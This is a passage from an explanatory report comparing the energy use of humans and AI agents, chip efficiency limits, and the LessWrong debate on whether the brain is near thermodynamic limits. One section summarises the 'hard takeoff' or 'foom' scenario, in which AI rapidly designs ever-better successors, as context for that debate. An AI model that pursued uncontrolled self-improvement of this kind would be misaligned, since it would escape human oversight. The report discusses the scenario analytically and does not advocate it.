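The agent uses 600 Wh, which is four times as much energy as the person's brain uses, slightly less than their whole body uses, and about a hundredth of what their way of life requires. People can therefore cite the same session to argue that AI is wasteful or that it is efficient, depending on which human figure they choose.

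The figure for the body also leaves out the energy used by the person's tools. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts, so it uses 350 Wh over seven hours of typing, two and a half times as much as his brain. Farming and food processing add more, because they use several times the energy that the food provides.

### Studies of human and AI footprints

The best-known studies use the wide boundary. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared greenhouse gas emissions, which track energy use fairly closely. They took a US resident's yearly emissions of 15 tonnes, about 1.7 kilograms an hour, and multiplied by the time a writer needs for a 250-word page. At Mark Twain's reported speed of 300 words an hour, the page comes to about 1,400 grams for a US resident and 180 grams for an Indian resident. They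 put a ChatGPT query at 2.2 grams, including 1.84 grams from training, assuming OpenAI retrained the model every month. The AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page than people, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

Later in 2024, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues used more cautious assumptions in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. For the human, they counted only the electricity an American uses at home, about 500 watts, or 0.85 kWh over the time it takes to write a 500-word page. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, used 0.0195 kWh for the same page, a human-to-AI ratio of 44. Counting each American's share of all US energy use would have raised the ratio to about 860. Across energy, carbon, water and cost, people's footprint per page was 40 to 150 times that of Llama-3-70B, and 1,200 to 4,400 times that of a much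 smaller model. In India, the energy ratio for Llama-3-70B was only 3.4, because the average person there uses about 40 watts of electricity at home, less than half the power their body uses.

Llama's advantage on the same page shrinks if we count only the energy used by the writer's body or brain. The body uses about 167 Wh in the 100 minutes the page takes, 8.6 times as much as Llama. The brain uses 33 Wh, only 1.7 times as much (own calculations), so a larger model could easily use more energy than the brain.

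*Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* (2026), a preprint, uses a wider boundary than either study. It puts a representative working American's energy use at 6,666 watts, including 13,000 miles of driving and 20,000 miles of flying a year. It divides a whole week of that energy, including sleep and weekends, over 40 working hours, which comes to 467 Wh per working minute. A 100-minute task therefore takes about 47 kWh, some 31,000 times the 1.5 Wh that the preprint assigns to a minute of AI text generation (own calculation). Counting only the body's 100 watts during the task, the ratio would be about 110. Both ratios depend on the assumption that one minute of AI work replaces 100 minutes of a person's.

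### What automating a task saves

Handing work to machines would not save the enormous amounts of energy these ratios suggest, because the person keeps using energy. Someone who has an AI write their report still eats and still flies to see their parents. Even their brain saves almost nothing, since it uses nearly the same power watching television as it does thinking hard.

Automation can change the energy that goes with the work, such as commuting and computer use. A worker who stops commuting 20 kilometres a day in a petrol car saves about 14 kWh at the preprint's fuel consumption, far more than the 600 Wh an agent session uses. Someone who works at home would save only the laptop's 350 Wh, so the same session would raise total energy use (own calculations). Earth911's *Understanding the environmental and community impact of AI and data centers* counts only the laptop and monitor, including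 their manufacture, and estimates that about 15 agent requests on average US power emit as much carbon as the devices do in 20 hours of research. The estimate is rough, but it covers something closer to what automation would save.

Ren and colleagues defend the wide boundary. They argue that an employer rents part of a person's life and pays wages that support the whole of it, so environmental accounts should treat work the same way. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for energy that people have already used, but it doesn't predict how energy use changes when a company replaces a writer with a model. The full saving would appear only if there were fewer people, or if those who lost work consumed less. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the freed time may bring new environmental harm, and that cheap AI writing may lead people to ask for more of it.

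### Quality and failed attempts

Neither of the 2024 studies compared the quality of the writing. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that the AI's text was good enough, and they left out revision, which both AI and human text may need. Checking can easily take more energy than generating the text, since by their figures a US resident who spends one minute typing a request accounts for about 15 times the emissions of the AI that answers it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared workers and agents on the same jobs, found that agents took 88% less time on tasks that both completed, but warned that people may still need to verify the results.

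Failed attempts also use energy. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, describe an agent that failed twice on a reasoning problem and then solved it. The attempts took 160, 167 and 159 joules, so counting only the successful one would leave out two thirds of the energy. They also found that agents used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy per correct answer as a single request to the same model. Agents used less only on calculations, which they could pass to a calculator and which the model alone usually got wrong.

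Zeinali and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison with people because they include how long experts took on the same tasks without AI. Another AI model judged whether each agent's work was at least as good as the expert's, without knowing which was which. Dividing GLM 5.2's average energy per attempt, including failed attempts, by its success rate gives its energy per success. The table compares this with the energy experts used on the tasks where the model succeeded (own calculations).

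| Occupation group | Success rate | Expert's time | Expert's brain | Expert's body | AI, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 80% | 3.7 hours | 73 Wh | 370 Wh | 120 Wh |
| Engineering | 69% | 6.1 hours | 120 Wh | 610 Wh | 200 Wh |
| Law | 60% | 1.3 hours | 26 Wh | 130 Wh | 170 Wh |
| Office and administration | 38% | 3.3 hours | 66 Wh | 330 Wh | 440 Wh |
| Health care | 28% | 3.0 hours | 61 Wh | 300 Wh | 440 Wh |

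The expert's brain used less energy than the model in all five groups. The expert's whole body used more energy than the model in software and engineering, but less in law, office work and health care, where either the model often failed or the expert was fairly quick. These figures are rough because software and law have only five tasks each, and the judging model's decisions matched those of human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. The AI figures also leave out cooling and the energy used by the person who would have to notice a failure and redo the work.

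The choice of model and hardware can change the result as much as the choice of occupation. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, produced 56% of GLM 5.2's economic value with 23% of the energy. In another test, running a model on eight H100 chips instead of one used more than three times the energy and finished only 22% sooner. Trying every task four times instead of once quadrupled GLM 5.2's energy use but raised the value of its work by only about a quarter. With AI to help them, the experts worked about 23% faster, and GLM 5.2 matched them about half as often.

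### The energy of learning

The comparison so far has mostly left out the energy that the person and the model used in learning to do the work, which was the point of Altman's remark about 20 years of food. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman then proposed a fairer comparison, between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses, and said that AI had "probably" caught up on that basis. Measurements support his claim for short answers. For long agent tasks, the result depends on which energy use is counted and how often the model succeeds.

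Grok 4's final training run used about as much energy as 3,000 to 18,000 people get from food between birth and age 20, at 17.5 MWh each (own calculation). The low end assumes the run took 50 million kWh and the high end 320 million.

The model's total is much larger, but many more users share it. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in late 2024. If a model of this size answered that many for a year, its final training run would add between 0.1 and 0.9 Wh to each message. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh, about twice most estimates for the answer alone, suggests that development roughly doubles the energy of a chat message. The person's 17.5 MWh, spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, adds about 220 Wh to each hour. That would raise the body's energy for the seven-hour job from 700 Wh to about 2.2 kWh (own calculations). However, people don't raise children only to produce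 workers, and most of what people learn in 20 years has nothing to do with their job.

Altman also wanted to count the energy used by the 100 billion people who came before, whose struggle to survive produced the human brain. But language models learned from text that people with those brains wrote, so that energy would have to count toward the totals for both people and AI.

People have an advantage in learning small things. Olin-Ammentorp points out that they learn on several timescales at once, from seconds to years, all on the same 100 watts. An employee who spends an hour learning how a firm files its invoices uses 100 Wh and then remembers the procedure. Unless its model is retrained, an AI agent has to read the filing instructions in every session and reread them at every step. Retraining is worth the energy only when the lesson will be useful across many sessions. If 10,000 employees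 needed the same lesson, they would use 1 MWh, because each would have to learn it separately (own calculation).

### Problems at the frontier

There are fewer energy measurements for the hardest tasks because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish any, though they do publish prices. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

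The price sets a rough upper limit on the electricity. If the provider at least covers its power bill, $3 can pay for no more than 18 kWh at 16.8 cents per kWh, the US household price that Bahi uses, or 50 kWh at the 6 cents a large buyer might pay. Both are below the physicist's share of US energy over an eight-hour day, about 74 kWh, so the machine uses less energy on the widest boundary. The limit is too loose to show whether the machine also uses less than the physicist's body, which uses 800 Wh in that time, or the brain, which uses 160 Wh (own calculations).

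Actual electricity use is probably far below the upper limit, since a provider also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. Couch's records work out at about 75 Wh per dollar. In Zeinali and colleagues' measurements, where hardware rental makes up most of the cost, the five models used between 19 and 62 Wh per dollar. At those rates, a $3 calculation takes roughly 60 to 230 Wh, which is less than the physicist's body uses in a day and about as much as the brain uses (own calculations). Electricity would then make up about 1% of the price. Ren and colleagues suspect that AI companies sell some services below cost, but the upper limit would still hold unless the subsidy covered nearly all of that cost.

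Price is a poor guide to energy when comparing models. On a problem about the motion of inertial particles, Astra cost $8 to $10, a DeepSeek model $1 to $3, and GLM $23 to $34 at list prices. GLM may have cost more because it used more tokens, and a cheaper model may also get the answer wrong. Failures hardly affect the energy estimate for Astra, because spreading the energy used on its one wrong answer over the 49 right ones adds only about 2% to each.

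## How much more efficient can chips become?

The figures so far are for the chips and models of 2026, and both keep improving. Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations computers performed per joule doubled about every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time rose to about 2.7 years (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). One operation took about 100 joules on a 1940s machine and takes picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on recent AI chips (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*).

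Voltage explains much of the slowdown. The energy needed to switch a transistor or charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage. For decades, designers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so each generation saved energy through both smaller size and lower voltage. Lowering the voltage this way stopped working in the 2000s because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. Chips still run at roughly 0.7 volts.

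### The trend in AI chips

AI chips have improved faster than that. Epoch AI found that leading chips become 40% more efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency about every two years. Zheng, Wang and colleagues found a similar trend for Nvidia's data-centre chips in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), with energy per 16-bit operation falling 31% a year. When they used the shortest number format each chip supports, energy per operation fell 42% a year.

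Efficiency gains at fixed precision have slowed, which the average does not show. The table combines Zheng and colleagues' data for three chips with the H100 and Rubin figures given earlier (own calculations).

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Change per year since the chip above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | +82% |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | +34% |
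| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 | +27% |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.7 | −13% |

Rubin falls below the B200 partly because Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating before release; at the original 1.8 kilowatts, the two would be about level. Nvidia also designed Rubin for 4-bit arithmetic, where it performs 15 trillion operations per joule. This is about a 215-fold improvement in ten years over the P100, which gained nothing from numbers shorter than 16 bits. Better 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of 25, and shorter numbers for a factor of nearly 9 (own calculation).

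A period of slow gains does not prove that the trend has ended. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance per watt of Google's TPUs rose only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 generations, then more than fivefold by 2025. Over the eight years from 2017, the gain was 29-fold. Half of the gain from 2023 to 2025 came from a faster 8-bit mode. Without that mode, the eight-year gain is about 15-fold, a doubling every two years (own calculation).

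### Which gains can run out

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) attributes a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single chip over ten years to shorter numbers (about 16-fold), more complex instructions (12.5-fold), better manufacturing processes (2.5-fold) and skipping zeros (twofold). Later slides hosted by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, put the rise at 5,000-fold over 12 years. Chips also drew more power, so efficiency rose 1,250-fold.

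Most of this improvement came from changing what the circuits do. Smaller transistors account for surprisingly little of it, though they have also helped indirectly by making room for more arithmetic circuits.

Of the ways to make chips more efficient, using shorter numbers has the least room left for improvement. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that developers have taken most of the easy gains and have little or no room to go lower. Even if a model could work with 1-bit numbers, the same rule implies that a chip would run only about four times faster than it does with 4-bit numbers.

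One way to specialise a chip is to give it more complex instructions. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy handling instructions, while an AI chip can start thousands of multiplications with one instruction. Google's first TPU, announced in 2016, delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the graphics chips of its day. Graphics chips have since adopted similar designs, so that gain can't be repeated. They still have some overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs around 4,800. After allowing for the chip's other functions, they estimate the excess at about tenfold.

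Transistors can still shrink, though slowly. Under the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Memory is also improving more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and Flamm (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As that gap grows, chips are likely to spend more time waiting for data.

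### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit must release, follows from an argument that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It uses entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. For *W* equally likely states, the entropy is

S = k ln W,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm.

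A memory cell that could equally well hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing it means forcing it to 0 whatever it held before. It then has only one possible state, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell lost. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

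Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at a room temperature of 20°C (293 kelvin) and 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ at body temperature (310 kelvin). Some published values are wrong. Sandberg's 2016 essay gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ for body temperature, and Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ at 300 kelvin, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.

One 4-bit operation on a Rubin chip takes about 66 femtojoules, enough to erase 23 million bits at the Landauer limit (own calculation). Chips can't become 23 million times more efficient, because an operation switches many transistors and each has to be reliable. Heat makes electrons jiggle, and the chance that a jolt carries one over an energy barrier of height *E* is about e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2 the chance is one half, too high to store a bit reliably. A barrier ten times as high cuts it to about one in a thousand, and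 one a hundred times as high to about one in 10³⁰ (own calculations). A chip with billions of transistors switching billions of times a second needs a barrier closer to 100 times kT ln 2.

### A ceiling for present transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become if they kept using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present chips. They counted the energy of a 4-bit operation as

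E = (heat per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

The first part covers the transistors and the second covers the wires between them, which store energy and lose it as heat whenever the signal changes. They ignored leakage because modern transistors leak very little. They gave each quantity a range of values that an extremely well optimised chip might reach.

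| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The low count of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time. The capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed in over a decade, so the high value is today's, and the low value assumes a tenfold reduction. At the geometric mean of each range, the transistors use about 52 attojoules per operation and the wires about 55 (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule (own calculation).

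They then drew random values from the ranges many times. The average, on a logarithmic scale, was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. A one-standard-deviation range therefore runs from about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which put the ceiling 207 times above the H100 and puts it about 130 times above the B200. Rubin can be compared directly at 4 bits, where the ceiling is about 310 times higher. The gap is wider because Rubin performs only 9 times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations, rather than the theoretical 16. The table shows how long the remaining gain over Rubin would last at Epoch AI's two-year doubling time and at the slower 2.7 years (own calculations).

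| Ceiling, 4-bit operations per joule | Gain left | Doublings | Years at 2 years each | Years at 2.7 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10¹⁴ | 62-fold | 6.0 | 12 | 16 |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310-fold | 8.3 | 17 | 22 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1,600-fold | 10.6 | 21 | 29 |

On the central estimate, chips would reach the ceiling between 2043 and 2048, though progress would probably slow before then. But manufacturers expect faster progress than the trend over the next few years. Nvidia's rival AMD projects 20 times more computing per watt in 2030 than in 2024, according to DataCenterNews, which would mean a doubling every 1.4 years. That projection is based on the expected performance of products AMD has not yet shipped.

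The ceiling may be too high for real AI work because it leaves out main memory. Ho and colleagues list a memory access at about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 4-bit number takes around 20 picojoules. That is 300 times the energy of a Rubin operation and almost 100,000 times the energy of an operation at the ceiling. A chip near the ceiling would have to reuse each number about that many times before arithmetic used as much energy as fetching (own calculations). Getting close to the ceiling will therefore take better memory as well as better arithmetic.

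Katti and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They put the minimum for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cite Ho and colleagues among their sources. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one, and Rubin's 4-bit operations already use less than 100 femtojoules.

### Ways past the ceiling

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to chips that calculate digitally with electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. Engineers are working on designs that drop one or more of these features.

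Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain, such as storing weights next to the circuits that use them and sending signals only when something changes. Katti and colleagues compare several of these chips with the H100.

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per joule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital | 15 | 2.3 W |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | 6.4 | 0.7 W |
| IBM HERMES | Analog and digital | 2.5 to 9.8 | 6.5 W |
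| BrainScaleS-2 | Analog and digital | 0.009 | 5.6 W |
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | 5.7 | 700 W |

Their H100 figure includes skipped zeros, and without them it is 2.8 trillion. That makes Loihi 2 about five times as efficient as the H100, but Rubin has since caught up with it at 4 bits. The comparison favors the small chips because they don't have to power 80 gigabytes of main memory. An operation on one chip may also do less than an operation on another. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that digital neuromorphic chips use ordinary CMOS transistors, so they can't beat the limits of CMOS devices. They can still save energy on moving data.

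Analog chips go further by calculating inside the memory, so they don't have to fetch the weights. HERMES stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny piece of material. Applying a voltage to it produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. But conductance varies from one piece to the next, and converting between analog and digital signals takes energy. HERMES performs 9.8 trillion operations per joule in its less precise mode and 2.5 trillion in its more precise one.

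Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be used first in sensors, drones and robots. Intel's earlier Loihi chip has steered an insect-sized drone using the drone's camera. Katti's team thinks large data centres are unlikely to adopt neuromorphic chips soon, because the chips' software is immature and they can't handle big batches of requests.

Optical links replace electrical wires with light, which loses little energy over distance. Google has used them between racks since its 2021 TPUs, and the 2025 generation connects 9,216 chips with them, using tiny movable mirrors to redirect the beams. Jouppi and colleagues report that copper still gave the best value within a rack. For Google, the main benefits of optical links have been connecting more chips and routing around broken machines. Light could cut the 1 to 10 picojoules that Ho and colleagues give for sending a bit off a chip,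 but it would not change the energy used for arithmetic.

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch using very little energy, but most designs need cooling to about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin uses (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules to remove one joule of heat. A superconducting 4-bit operation would therefore have to release less than 0.9 femtojoules to beat Rubin's 66 femtojoules, and real refrigerators use much more energy than perfect ones. Cooling doesn't get around the Landauer limit either, because the limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but the ideal refrigerator multiplies the energy used by exactly 75 (own calculations). Engineers have built working superconducting processors in laboratories, but these are far smaller than AI chips.

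Reversible computing is the only one of these routes that could in principle go below the Landauer limit. The limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. It computes an answer, copies it into blank memory, and then undoes the computation to clear its workspace. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) prove in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that such copying can release arbitrarily little heat, if the energy needed to blank the memory isn't counted. But a machine that runs for years has to reuse its memory, and the limit applies to every bit of old answers it erases. The energy saving is still large if a long calculation leaves a short answer.

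The circuits must also charge each wire gradually so that they can recover the energy they put into it. Taking ten times as long to charge a wire cuts the loss roughly tenfold, but it slows the chip, so a data centre would need more chips for the same output. Ho and colleagues note that the approach would need a substantial redesign of present chips. Researchers have so far built small test circuits, and a reversible AI chip that could be compared with a Rubin is still a long way off.

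### Software

The energy of an AI answer depends on more than the chip:

energy per answer = (operations per answer ÷ operations per joule) × overhead

The overhead is a data centre's total power divided by the power its AI chips draw. It is about 2.5 if the chips draw 40% of the total, the share given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so removing all of it would cut energy use by at most a factor of 2.5. The number of operations per answer can fall much further, and no known law of physics sets a minimum for it.

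Developers reduce the count by training small models on the outputs of large ones, or by building models that use only some of their weights for each token. Better scheduling keeps chips busier, so they waste less power, but it doesn't change the count.

The energy Google uses per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which shows how fast such changes can work. If its chips improved at the usual 40% a year, a factor of about 24 came from software, smaller models and fuller use of machines (own calculation). Better hardware alone would take about ten years to produce a 33-fold gain. But the median can also fall because people send easier prompts or because Google sends more of them to a smaller model, so it doesn't measure the energy for a fixed piece of work. A company that has just fixed its worst inefficiencies also can't expect the same gain again the next year.

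Developers have used most of these savings to train larger models. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the computing used to train such a model has grown about 2.8-fold a year (own calculation).

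## Would an efficient brain put a ceiling on AI?

By some measures, the best chips of 2026 already match the brain's operations per joule, and ordinary transistors could probably become a few hundred times more efficient. The brain might be another clue to how much room is left. If evolution brought the brain close to the limits of physics, an AI that matched people would have little left to gain from better hardware. The longest argument about this took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, and began with a claim that brains are very wasteful.

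### Yudkowsky's half a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that the brain is far from the limits of energy efficiency. He compared it with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. The enzyme wastes almost no energy, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane after every spike. He wrote that this pumping makes the brain use roughly half a million times as much energy for computing as thermodynamics requires at its temperature. General intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expected the brain's software to be far from optimal too.

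The size of the gap depends on how many bits a synaptic operation has to erase. Olin-Ammentorp's 29 to 290 femtojoules per operation could erase 10 to 100 million bits at the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure is about right if each operation needs 20 to 200 erasures (own calculation).

The physicist Jess Riedel took a similar view in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*. He thought it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, releases heat without computing anything, and even a nerve that only tells a leg to kick uses far more energy than its short message requires. But he added that useful computers are nowhere near the limit either, because reaching it is an extraordinarily hard engineering problem.

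Yudkowsky's number matters for how far AI could improve after it reaches human level. An AI that can do AI research could help design its successor, which could design a better one. If this loop runs within days or weeks, it is often called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell explained that if the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits, hardware could improve by about that much after machines match the brain. He thought this would normally take two decades, or much less if AI sped up the research. At the two-year doubling time of recent AI chips, it would normally take 40 years (own calculation).

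Yudkowsky also expected large gains from speed. Most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in a row in half a second. A chip can run a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can work through a thousand parallel steps in turn, but a parallel machine often can't split up steps that depend on each other. He concluded that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

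### Cannell's case

Cannell estimated the least energy a computer like the brain could use and found that the brain was already close to it. His argument has three steps.

**A reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt.** An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains from one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 eV, too little to hold a bit reliably. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%. At 1 eV the error rate is about one in 10¹⁷ (own calculation), low enough for a computer that switches billions of times a second.

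**Wires lose energy in proportion to their length.** Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about as long as the wavelength of an electron, or 1 nanometre. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes as much energy as storing it, so a reliable signal loses about 1 eV per nanometre. That is roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 femtojoules at a lower voltage with error correction. Real chip wires fall in this range, and he took this as strong support for his model. The brain's axons and dendrites have a total length of about a billion metres and carry around 10 bits a second each, so moving signals through them takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

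**Synapses act as analog multipliers.** A synapse passes on a stronger or weaker signal by letting more or fewer ions through. If *N* ions cross at random, the number varies by about √N. To tell apart 256 signal strengths (8 bits), √N can be at most N/256, so the synapse needs at least 65,536 ions (own calculation). Cannell estimated about 100,000 ions, which take about 6,000 eV, or 1 femtojoule, to move. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, that adds 0.1 to 1 watt.

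The total minimum is between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell put the brain's power at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the minimum (own calculation). He concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, human axons may also be about as thin as physics allows, though thinness is not the same as energy efficiency.

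The synapse estimate depends heavily on precision. At 5 bits, close to the measured average Cannell cites for real synapses, the same formula requires only about 1,000 ions, 64 times fewer than at 8 bits (own calculation). He defended 8 bits because artificial networks need about that much precision to learn, and because the most precise synapses use most of the energy. If he was wrong, his conclusion depends almost entirely on the wires.

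Cannell also thought that the brain's slowness made sense. A machine that copied its design would draw about 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second and about 10 megawatts at a billion, in a volume far too small to cool. Ordinary graphics chips avoid that problem but have to fetch their weights from memory. Moving 10¹⁵ bits of weights over 3 centimetres takes about 3 kilojoules by his wire estimate, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. He expected AI hardware to become more like the brain, with memory and computing in the same place. He concluded that AI would reach human level only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend of shrinking transistors, when most of the easy gains were gone.

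### Recovering energy and moving bits

Cannell repeated the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* in April 2023, and the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied within days in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023). DaemonicSigil accepted that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but pointed out that erasing the bit doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat. A computer can lower the barrier gradually and recover most of the energy, much as an electric car recovers some of its energy when it brakes. Only the Landauer limit, about one fiftieth of Cannell's figure, has to become heat.

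In the same reply, DaemonicSigil objected to the analog synapses, since a machine can multiply digitally. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most its 16 input bits. At 0.02 eV each, that is 0.32 eV, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV (own calculation). DaemonicSigil also argued that moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stopped it could recover the energy that set it moving.

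Cannell responded that these savings require reversible computing or unusual wiring, such as superconducting or optical connections. Brains and ordinary chips do turn the full energy of each bit into heat, and light's wavelength is too long for it to replace the short, dense wires inside a chip. This is a reasonable engineering point, but it has much less authority than his original claim, because engineers often get around practical obstacles that once looked permanent, while nobody expects to get around the laws of thermodynamics.

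Two days after DaemonicSigil's post, the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). Cannell's analysis had impressed him, but he couldn't judge it himself. He promised to reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims, whichever side they took.

In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky pointed out that a synapse sends each signal with around 10,000 transmitter molecules, which the cell then has to pump back, along with thousands of ions. He asked how this could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, which takes far more work than switching one bit. Yudkowsky replied that this still didn't explain why the brain needs so many molecules. The calculation above gives part of the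 answer, since random variation means that more precision takes many more particles. How many the brain needs depends on how much precision it uses.

### Wires and the coaxial cable

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles. When the voltage rises at one end of a short chip wire, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. A signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses a 100-micrometre wire in under a picosecond (calculated for this report), while the voltage takes about 100 picoseconds to change. The tiles never hold different bits, so the wire doesn't have to erase and rewrite a bit at each one.

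The energy goes into charging the wire, which works like a small capacitor (a store of electric charge). For a wire of length *L* with capacitance *c* per metre, a bit takes about

E ≈ ½ × c × L × V²

on average. The half is there because the wire only needs charging or discharging when a bit differs from the one before it, about half the time. With Ho and colleagues' value for present wires, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, and Byrnes's 0.5 volts, this comes to 25 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (own calculation). That falls inside Cannell's range of 10 to 100, even though nothing in the formula refers to tiles or to the Landauer limit.

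Chips use 0.5 volts because their transistors need about that much to switch reliably. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal well above the electrical noise. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so present wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they would at 0.7 millivolts (own calculation, (500/0.7)²). Byrnes rounded this to a million. He listed several ways to lower the wire voltage, including tiny voltage converters and switches that work at lower voltages, but did not expect chip factories to adopt them soon.

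A LessWrong user called spxtr found a simpler counterexample in an ordinary coaxial cable, the kind that carries radio signals. Gietelink Oldenziel's award post, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), quotes the calculation, which runs as follows:

1. A 100-metre length of the cable loses 10.9 decibels at 5 gigahertz, so only about 8% of the power gets through. If 1 watt goes in, about 0.08 watts come out and 0.92 watts become heat.
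2. The noise from heat in the cable is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 370 × 5 × 10⁹ is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
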